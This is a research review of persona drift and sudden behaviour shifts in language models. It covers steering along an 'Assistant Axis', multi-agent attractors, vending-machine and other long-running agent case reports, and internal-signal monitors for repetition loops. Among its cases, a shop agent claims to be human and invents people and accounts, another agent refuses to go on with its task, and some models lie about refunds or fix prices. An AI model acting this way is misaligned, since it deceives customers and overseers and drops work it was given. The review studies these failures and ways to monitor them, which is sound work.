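In the early and much-cited *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be very joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as a language detector.

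On average across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also increasingly followed its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's replies.

The average declined gradually, but individual conversations may have switched abruptly. A reply is usually either in French or not, so a model that stops using French probably does so from one round to the next.

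Li and colleagues also measured attention to the system prompt, using one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B in 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before its next one. Simple attention dilution would lower the share with every added token, whoever wrote it. If this head is typical, a model is more likely to lose an assigned persona when the user's new text arrives than partway through a long reply. This fits poorly with Johnson and Huo's theory, which places the tipping point inside a single response. But the model has about a thousand heads, and the researchers note that they saw attention and behavior decline together but did not show that one caused the other.

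### How the Assistant Axis is built

The most detailed study of the default character is by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built the axis in four steps:

1. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive mind, and had the model answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
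2. A judge model removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role.
3. They averaged the hidden states over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and subtracted the average role vector from the result.

The difference is the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto it means that the model's hidden states resemble those of its default character. The axis also nearly matches the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are at one end, and ghost, bard and hermit are at the other.

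To check that the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues pushed the hidden states along it while the models wrote. Pushing away from the assistant made the models more willing to claim another identity. When instructed to act as a debugger, Qwen normally called itself Qwen, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushing toward the assistant made the models less likely to comply when a user assigned them a villainous role to extract harmful advice.

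### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion about AI. Another model played the user. They repeated the experiment with three models in that role, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to make sure that the results did not depend on any one of them.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they drifted much further away from the assistant persona. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users.

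The published curves are averages, so they can't rule out jumps in single conversations. Each point also averages only the conversations that reached that turn. If the conversations far from the assistant's end tended to run longer, the average would fall even if no conversation moved.

To find out what causes the drift, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors and used them to predict the projection of the next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how much the projection had changed since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away.

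Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. Their regressions don't establish this because they omit the previous position as a predictor. The high percentages may also partly reflect the topic. A message about a traumatic memory looks very different from one about a software test, so a regression could predict the position quite well just by distinguishing the four conversation areas. Fixed differences between conversations caused a similar problem in the regression on harmful chat logs.

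### What single conversations show

The paper includes single conversations and plots four of them turn by turn. In three, the projection falls over many turns. In one, a user who believes Qwen is becoming conscious keeps rejecting its cautious answers, and Qwen eventually tells the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Qwen encourages a lonely user to withdraw from other people. In the third, Llama begins with a standard statement about providing assistance and ends by endorsing a user's wish to leave the world behind.

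These conversations look like gradual drift, but the user's messages also become more extreme from turn to turn. A model that responded only to the latest message could produce much the same curve. The researchers also chose these conversations as illustrations, which makes them weak evidence of how often drift is gradual.

The fourth conversation changes abruptly because the user instructs Qwen in the first message to play a broker of insider information. Qwen's replies start far from the assistant's end. The projection drops further when the user asks about the broker's background and rises when the user asks for ordinary explanations. After several explanations it returns to the normal range, and Qwen then refuses to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The return takes several turns, so the earlier conversation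 must have some influence beyond the latest message.

### Harmful answers and activation capping

Leaving the assistant's character doesn't always lead to harm. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave each model one of the 275 roles, asked it a harmless question, and followed up with a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant. Replies close to the assistant's end very rarely led to harm. Because the researchers assigned the roles, this test doesn't show how often spontaneous drift ends in a harmful answer.

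The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection. At each chosen layer, and with $v$ scaled to length one, they replace the hidden state $h$ with

$$h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

where $\tau$ is the minimum. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 8, nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the formula adds 2 units of $v$ and brings it up to 5. They set $\tau$ near the average for ordinary assistant replies and found that they had to apply it at several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

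The best settings cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings by comparing many on these same measures. None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play, where the user may want the model to leave the assistant's character. The capped Qwen did still agree to play the broker.

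The evidence on drift itself comes from the four conversations, which the researchers replayed with capping on. In the replays, the models redirected the isolated users toward other people and no longer reinforced the delusion. The replays reused the original user messages, so the simulated user kept escalating even when the model's new replies might have calmed a real user.

### Two models without a human

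Conversations between two models can show how personas drift without user messages, which may cause most of the drift in ordinary conversations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. The company called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did. If each reply were 20% warmer than the one before, warmth would increase about 38-fold over twenty replies, so a constant rate of growth could look like a sudden change near the end.

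Ko and Geiping (2026) summarize that case in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* and look for attractors in other models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, first between two copies of the same model and then between different models. They used a separate program to convert each reply into a vector, then subtracted the average for its topic so the remaining differences came mainly from the models. They define an attractor as a region where one model's final replies tend to end up, whatever the topic.

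All the debates on a topic began from the same opening statement, and each model's average path then moved gradually away from the others. The study doesn't define when a debate enters an attractor, so its results don't show how many turns entry takes. The average paths show no sudden jump, though individual debates might.

The evidence for separate regions is weaker than it first appears. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own replies, and interpret any score above one as separation. But for models $A$ and $B$, with spreads $W_A$ and $W_B$ and average positions $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the score is

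$$\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

which can never be less than one. Two identical models would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table score below that. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, gives 0.07 for grouping the final replies by model. This is statistically significant, but it means that the regions overlap heavily.

An attractor should also make debates that start differently become more alike, but only three of the eight models varied less between topics at the end than at the beginning. For the other five, the variation grew by 31% to 159%. "Attractor" is therefore a loose term here for a model's typical style late in a debate.

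The models differed in style. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, Grok 4.1 remained the most argumentative, and Nemotron became emphatic but agreed with nearly everything. When different models debated, each usually moved partway toward its partner's style. How far it moved depended on the model, with GPT-4.1 nano moving 67% of the way on average and Claude Haiku only 27%.

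Across all the debates, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, while hedging fell by about three quarters. The models drifted toward mutual approval even though they started with opposing roles and had no human user.

### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level. They compared three open models with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for good behavior. In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of shops and airlines. At each turn, they measured the divergence $D_t$ between the tested model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, which is zero when the probabilities match exactly.

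The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. To test for a force pulling it back to an equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

and treated a negative $b$ as evidence for one. In the rewriting task without reminders, $b$ was −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

If each turn's divergence is independent noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value will on average be followed by an ordinary one, and the fitted slope will be about −1. Drift that closed a fifth of the remaining gap to a plateau each turn would have a slope of −0.2. An eight-turn conversation also has only seven turn-to-turn changes, and this method tends to estimate slopes that are too negative in such short series. The results therefore fit a divergence that was roughly constant from the start at least as well as one that drifted and then settled.

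Comparing against the reference can also miss drift, because GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the model under test. If that conversation has already moved away from the user's goal, GPT-4.1's responses may also depart from that goal, and the two models can agree even though both have drifted.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about a school day. The student wrote half of the 28 messages in each conversation. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 without reaching a plateau.

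The score fell much faster at first. A line with a bend after the eighth message fitted much better than a straight one. After the bend, the score fell by about 2.4 points with each new rating, which implies a drop of about 8 points between the first two. The researchers placed the bend there in advance because that was where their interventions started, so it isn't a turning point they found in the data.

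Part of this decline could have occurred even if the model stayed in character, because the judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already described the day's troubles has less reason to show new symptoms. But when the researchers repeated the full character description just before a reply, the average score rose by 0.8 points over that stretch, while it fell by 5.2 points over stretches without the repeated description. The model could still play the character late in the conversation, so it had not simply run out of things to say.

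Leins and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the earlier one. The two studies measure different things. Also, a customer's conversation keeps returning to the customer's goal, while nothing in a chat about school indicates how the student should behave.

### A shift in the first steps of coding sessions

The best evidence on when drift begins comes from *ContextEcho*, for which Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people using AI agents for real work, mostly programming. They copied the sessions at many points and asked a model questions such as which programming language it liked best. A judge gave 3 points to an answer that disclaimed personal preferences, as the default assistant does, and 0 to one that chose Python. The drift score is how far the model's points fall below what it gets on the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

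In one session, they measured four Anthropic models at closely spaced points:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step, Sonnet 4.6 shifted somewhere between steps 5 and 25, and Opus 4.1 never shifted. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the rise for Sonnet 4.6 is barely distinguishable from noise, and the rise for Haiku between steps 1 and 5 could be noise. After step 25, a thousand or more further steps made little difference.

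Ding and colleagues also plotted each of the 57 sessions for Claude Sonnet 5 separately, and none showed a clear trend or jump. In most of these tests the model saw only a fixed amount of text, about 30,000 characters, so its input could not keep growing. When they supplied the full text, the change from beginning to end was 0.01, with a range of −0.17 to 0.18. The model's average drift was only about 0.17, so even this test could have missed a change that was large relative to that average.

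Shuffled text from a session, or text from an unrelated session, had about the same effect as the real history. The shift therefore seems to be a response to being in the middle of technical work, which a model can detect almost immediately, and to depend little on the particular sequence of events.

The measured size of the drift depends on which model judges it. For Claude Sonnet 5, five judge models gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17, which were inconsistent on whether there was any drift. Differences between the tested models were more stable. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

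The different measures also don't always agree, and a model can look like the assistant on the Assistant Axis without sounding like it to a judge. Ding and colleagues took Qwen 3 32B after it had drifted and pushed its hidden states back along the axis. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell slightly. They changed only one layer, while Lu and colleagues needed several, so a broader intervention might have worked.

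### Steady, saturating or sudden

How drift develops over a conversation depends largely on what the conversation contains. In a technical session, the style is set at once and then stays much the same, so drift appears early and then levels off. When a user grows more distressed or insistent, each turn puts new pressure on the model's persona, and the drift continues. An assigned character that nobody mentions again fades quickly at first and then more slowly. *Model vs. User* (2026), which tracks the values that models express, reports a similar early decline, from a strong statement in the first reply to a milder position closer to the user's.

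But user messages are only part of the explanation. Li et al. and Ding et al. both kept the final question fixed and got different answers after different histories. An experiment that combined each of several histories with each of several final messages could measure how much each factor contributes, but none of these studies ran one.

Persona changes can also be temporary. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with an assistant for older adults and found 214 episodes in which the assistant departed from its set role, for example by crossing a boundary. The episodes lasted 2.1 replies on average. They were most common in exercise and health sessions, where they affected 3% of replies at the start and 38% about two thirds of the way through. This rise may reflect brief departures becoming more common rather than a steady loss of the role.

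A sudden and lasting change of persona therefore remains possible, but these studies don't show one happening without a prompt from the user. In the clearest abrupt change, Qwen adopted the persona of an insider-information broker after a direct instruction and dropped it after a few ordinary questions.

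## Case reports from long-running and deployed systems

The best-known cases of models suddenly going wrong come from agents that ran for days or weeks, some of them with real customers. A well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and its log may show what happened beforehand. But one case can't show how common the failure is, and a single run rarely reveals the cause.

### Shopkeepers that misread a delivery date

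In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had nine models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and told a second agent to do physical work such as filling the machine. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

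Breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent tried to stock the machine with goods that would arrive later in the day. The second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models went looking for other explanations. In the most famous run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the following:

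| Message | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 190 | Searched the web for emergency contacts |
| 193 | Emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical failure |
| 245 | Announced that the business was closing |
| 311 | Reported the $2 daily fee as an unauthorized charge |
| 359 | Wrote to the FBI about a financial cybercrime |
| 391 | Refused to continue because "the business is dead" |
| 430 | Declared the business physically nonexistent |
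| 1,076 | Returned an empty message, the last of the run |

The model also acted as if ten days without sales would end the simulation. The actual condition was ten days without paying the fee, and the model still had $476.

The escalation in this run from the first emergency search to the refusal took about 200 messages, roughly as long as everything before it. The run as a whole therefore doesn't fit the definition of a regime shift, though a few quotations from it make it look like a sudden collapse. Each step also made some sense given the one before. For example, if the business really had closed, the daily fee would have been an improper charge.

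The worst run by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, is a better candidate for a sudden shift because it involves a change of format, which can happen from one message to the next. The same delivery mistake led the model to look for someone who could fix the problem. Then, around message 700, it started writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them. It repeatedly wrote that it was advancing to the next day but never did so in the remaining 1,300 or so messages.

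The model's own text may have kept this loop going, as in the laboratory studies of repetition. If each announcement and the automatic reminder after it took about 30 tokens together, those messages would add up to about 20,000 tokens, two thirds of the model's context. Nobody tested this explanation by editing the history. Khanal and colleagues' meltdown alarm would not help here because it relies on the variety of recent tool calls, and the model had stopped making any.

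Claude 3.5 Haiku went wrong much more slowly. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then complained by email every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second over about 77 simulated days.

At least one model recovered after more than 800 messages in a failed state. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and by message 970 it was writing pleas for something to do. It then began writing about itself as a character in a story who listlessly checks the inbox. At message 1,081, the character reread a delivery email and noticed that it was dated after the attempt to stock the vending machine. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

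Five runs per model are too few to estimate precisely how often models break down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. A model that fails in two of five runs could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

### Did the breakdowns follow the filling of the memory?

Backlund and Petersson also asked whether long input explains the breakdowns. They compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.17, so they concluded that growing input can't be the whole explanation.

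That correlation depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that they come from one run. Causation may also run in the opposite direction, because an agent that has stopped working and only waits for the next day writes very little, so its memory takes many simulated days to fill.

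The order of events is better evidence. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory was full (51 days after, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Once the memory is full, the model's input stops growing, so further attention dilution from growing text can't explain the failure. But the software also starts dropping the oldest messages at that point, and Sonnet never read back the long daily summaries it wrote in its notes, so lost information remains a possible cause.

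When the researchers varied the memory of GPT-4o mini between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. The model's earlier mistakes may have harmed its later work, as in the experiments that planted errors in a model's history. But each setting had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### False beliefs in a Pokémon game

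Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a much longer run, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game Pokémon Blue after 813 hours. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had connected the model to the game. A second run, with the supporting software fixed in advance, took 406.5 hours.

When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so the repetition began far below its limit. Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no counts. Context length may not be the cause, since an agent stuck in a maze will fill its context with repeated moves. The tendency was observed over many hours, which also doesn't show whether the repetition began abruptly.

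The report gives more detail about false beliefs. In later remakes of the game, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard. The tea doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue, but Gemini spent many hours trying to find it.

The software helped such errors persist because it replaced the agent's history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. A false statement in a summary or a list of goals could therefore remain after the text it came from was gone. Google calls this context poisoning and says it often took a very long time to undo. Another copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's work every 25 turns to catch hallucinations, but this reviewer sometimes caused the fixations itself. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which seems to have prevented several such errors.

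The report also describes what it calls "agent panic". When the agent's Pokémon were low on health, the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and its play became visibly worse. It stopped using its route-planning tool for whole stretches. The behavior occurred often enough that viewers of the live stream recognized it. It resembles a regime shift with a visible trigger, although the report doesn't say when it began or how long it lasted. The worse play may not have been caused by the repeated reasoning, since a dangerous position is also harder to play well.

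### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

Andon Labs next tested its shopkeeper in the real world. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025.

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

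Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to employees and returned to normal work.

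The change was short compared with the month around it, and Anthropic writes that Claudius seemed to "snap into" the role. But the first invented fact came hours before the claim to wear a blazer, and the published account gives times of day rather than messages, so it doesn't show exactly when the change began. The role lasted roughly a day. Claudius recovered through another invention, which let it drop the role without contradicting what it had already said.

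Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. The instructions may have contributed, since they described the model as both a vending machine owner with a home office and a digital agent, but one episode isn't enough to test this idea.

Claudius's first error, inventing a colleague, was ordinary, but agents that do this don't usually go on to claim a human body. Claudius had also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, describes another agent that invented a four-person pricing team and named its members when a user asked.

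### What newer models did

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shop also got better tools and stricter procedures, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

A different failure appeared after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and drifted into messages such as "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". The episodes resemble the "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. As in those conversations, both agents ran on the same model and no human messages interrupted them. More forceful instructions eventually solved the problem.

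Andon Labs reports a similar escalation across many of the models it tested. The models' language seemed to grow more dramatic as they read their own and each other's messages, and in extreme cases they stopped using their tools effectively. In one case, customers asked for refunds that only human staff could issue, and the staff did not respond for a while. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent wrote screens of text in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs describes the escalation as growing over time but did not measure how fast it grew or how often it happened.

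Agents running simulated shops have improved too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds delays and adversarial suppliers. The trade magazine Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, when three models ran competing machines. The best average net worth in the original test was $2,218. The two tests differ too much to compare these figures directly, but an agent that stops working in its third week couldn't earn as much as Claude Opus 5 did.

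In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says that his team's attention has shifted from how much the agents earn to how they earn it, because newer models fix prices and lie about refunds. Good average scores don't prove that breakdowns have stopped. Scores on the newer test average five runs per model, and a failure that occurs in one of every twenty runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

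### Errors that enter long before the failure

In most of these stories, an ordinary mistake comes well before the striking behavior. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 95 failed runs from two public collections. In nearly all of these runs, teams of agents were answering questions.

In one benchmark run, an agent at a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, which might be all that someone watching the run would notice.

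For each of the 95 failed runs, the researchers had Claude read the whole log and mark the earliest fault whose consequences lasted to the end of the run. The median fault came 18% of the way through. In 88 of the runs, people had already labeled a decisive mistake. The fault Claude marked came before that mistake in 37 of them, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven.

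This is good evidence that an error can stay in the record for a long time, but it doesn't measure how suddenly behavior changed. The study dates the visible symptom to the final wrong output or the end of the run, so a long gap between fault and symptom mostly means the fault came early. In 72 of the runs, the agents delivered a wrong result but may never have looked broken. Many runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group and 33 in the other. Looking for the earliest fault also favors early steps. The researchers checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude placed the origin of the error after the labeled step, but they did not measure how well its annotations agree with a human annotator's.

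Selecting only failed runs also biases the results. Wang and colleagues report 34 runs in which agents responded to a problem but never fully removed the error. Runs in which agents did remove it would probably have succeeded, and so would not be in the collection. The figure for unused evidence has the same bias. Including successful runs would show how often agents make similar mistakes and correct them, which the recovery study discussed earlier suggests is common.

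In one system's logs, a coordinating agent often noticed that the team was going in circles and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but didn't correct the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

The most abrupt failures in the collection were crashes triggered by the model provider's content filter, not cases of the model losing track of its task. In 26 of the 58 runs by that system, the filter rejected a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. Researchers counting sudden failures have to rule out this kind of crash first.

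### Turning a story into a rate

Published case reports overrepresent sudden failures because people write up what surprises them, and sudden failures are more surprising than slow ones. If one failure in ten is sudden, and sudden failures are ten times as likely to be published, just over half of the published cases will be sudden. Petersson mentions one slow failure, a Stockholm café that lost about $6,000 over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ordered too much stock and was easy to fool.

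Editing can also make a slow change look fast. The published extracts from Gemini 2.0 Flash's vending run jump from message 245, where the model calmly reports failure, to message 969, just before it starts begging. They omit the roughly 700 messages in between.

Petersson calls the difficulty of learning from one real event the "N=1 problem", and Andon Labs has begun to recreate real situations in repeatable simulations. After a radio host running on Gemini played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request, the company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

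The radio incident was a single bad decision, but the method would also work for a shift within a run. If Anthropic still has Claudius's full context from March 31, it could restart the model many times from just before and just after the invented conversation with Sarah. Comparing how often each set of restarts ends with a claim to be human would show how much that first invention mattered. Restarts from later messages would show when the model became unlikely to drop the claim.

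## Predicting a shift from signals inside the model

Agent logs show what a model wrote before it went wrong, but not the attention weights, hidden states and token probabilities it computed. If these change before the text does, a monitor that reads them could stop or redirect the model in time. Researchers have found many internal signals that accompany failure, but most reveal a failure that has already begun or a task that was too hard from the start. Only a few give any warning of when the model's behavior will shift.

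### Recognizing, detecting and predicting

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for a monitor: recognizing that a finished text contains a failure, detecting a failure while it is happening, and predicting one before it starts. Only prediction leaves time to prevent the failure.

Researchers usually score monitors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failed text scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. De Negri and colleagues show that a monitor can have a high AUC without giving early warning. They studied repetition loops that lasted until the model reached its limit of 4,096 tokens. As a comparison, they tested a rule that flags only the last token of any answer that reaches the limit. Its AUC was above 0.998 for all three models, although it can't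 flag a loop until the model has run out of tokens.

They also cite a hospital model for predicting sepsis, which had an AUC of 0.87 over all its predictions but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing, for predictions made before clinicians had begun tests or treatment.

Duan and colleagues' work on loops shows the same gap. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text, and got AUCs of 0.996 to 1.000 for two models. They then used the linear probe to predict loops. For Qwen3-8B, where its AUC was 0.998, it gave early warning of 64% of loops and raised false alarms on 30% of answers that didn't loop. The sentences just before a loop may still look much like normal reasoning, which would make them harder to detect than text that is already repeating.

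### A loop predictor, step by step

The predictor covers statement loops, in which a reasoning model repeats whole sentences. After each sentence $i$, it averages the last-layer hidden states of the sentence's tokens into one vector $h_i$ and computes a score:

$$x_i=w\cdot h_i+b$$

The probe learned the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples. A positive score means that the sentence resembles looping text. Single sentences often score high by chance, so the predictor keeps a running total, known as a cumulative sum:

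$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

Duan and colleagues set $r$ to the average score of runs that don't loop. The total $S$ rises when a sentence scores above this average and falls when one scores below it, but never drops below zero. The predictor raises an alarm when $S$ stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive sentences, at least three.

Suppose that $r$ is −1, the threshold is 4, and the alarm needs three sentences in a row:

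| Sentence | Score $x$ | $x-r$ | Total $S$ | Above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | No |
| 4 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | No |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 | Yes, alarm |

The score peaks at sentence 3, but this is a single spike, and the total falls back. The moderately high scores that continue from sentence 6 onward trigger the alarm.

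Duan and colleagues tested the predictor on eight reasoning models with greedy decoding, using about as many looping answers as healthy ones. These are the ranges across the models:

| Alarm rule | Loops caught early | False positive rate | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence above the threshold | 72–86% | 40–62% | 1,470–2,270 tokens |
| Several sentences in a row | 64–76% | 24–34% | 1,310–1,870 tokens |

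The lead times, roughly 37 to 51 sentences under the stricter rule, are long enough to act on, but they cover only the loops that the predictor caught early.

The false alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most answers don't loop, although Duan and colleagues describe it as low. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the predictor had a 76% early detection rate and a 28% false positive rate. If 50 of 1,000 answers looped, it would give early warning of 38 loops and raise 266 false alarms, so about one warning in eight would be right. If each alarm triggered an instruction to conclude at once, more than a quarter of the answers that don't loop would end early.

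The false positive rate is also hard to reconcile with the described method. Duan and colleagues report setting the threshold at one to two times the highest total seen in 50 healthy calibration runs. A new healthy run of the same kind should exceed that highest total only about 2% of the time. The observed false positive rate was more than ten times that, so either the test runs differed from the calibration runs or the researchers set the threshold differently.

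The choice of $r$ may contribute. Because $r$ equals the average healthy score, the total doesn't tend to fall in healthy text. If the scores vary independently, the total will grow roughly with the square root of the number of sentences, so long healthy answers will set off more false alarms than short ones. Setting $r$ between the healthy and looping averages would reduce these false alarms.

The lead times depend on what counts as the onset. Duan and colleagues measure from the first verbatim repetition, so some of the early alarms may detect a loop of ideas that began before the wording repeated. This hardly matters to a user who wants to save tokens, but such an alarm would not show that the reasoning before the loop contained a warning sign.

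### Warnings at a fixed rate of false alarms

De Negri and colleagues used a stricter test. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at temperature 0.7. They placed the onset at the first token of the loop's first cycle, before anything has repeated. They trained probes to fire starting 256 tokens before that point, and set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in a separate validation set would trigger the alarm.

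The paper reports how many loops each monitor flagged, and what share of those alarms came before the onset. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all loops that received a warning:

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at random tokens | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Low next-token entropy | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Share of recent text that repeats earlier text | 27% | 36% | 20% |
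| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 66% | 59% | 26% |
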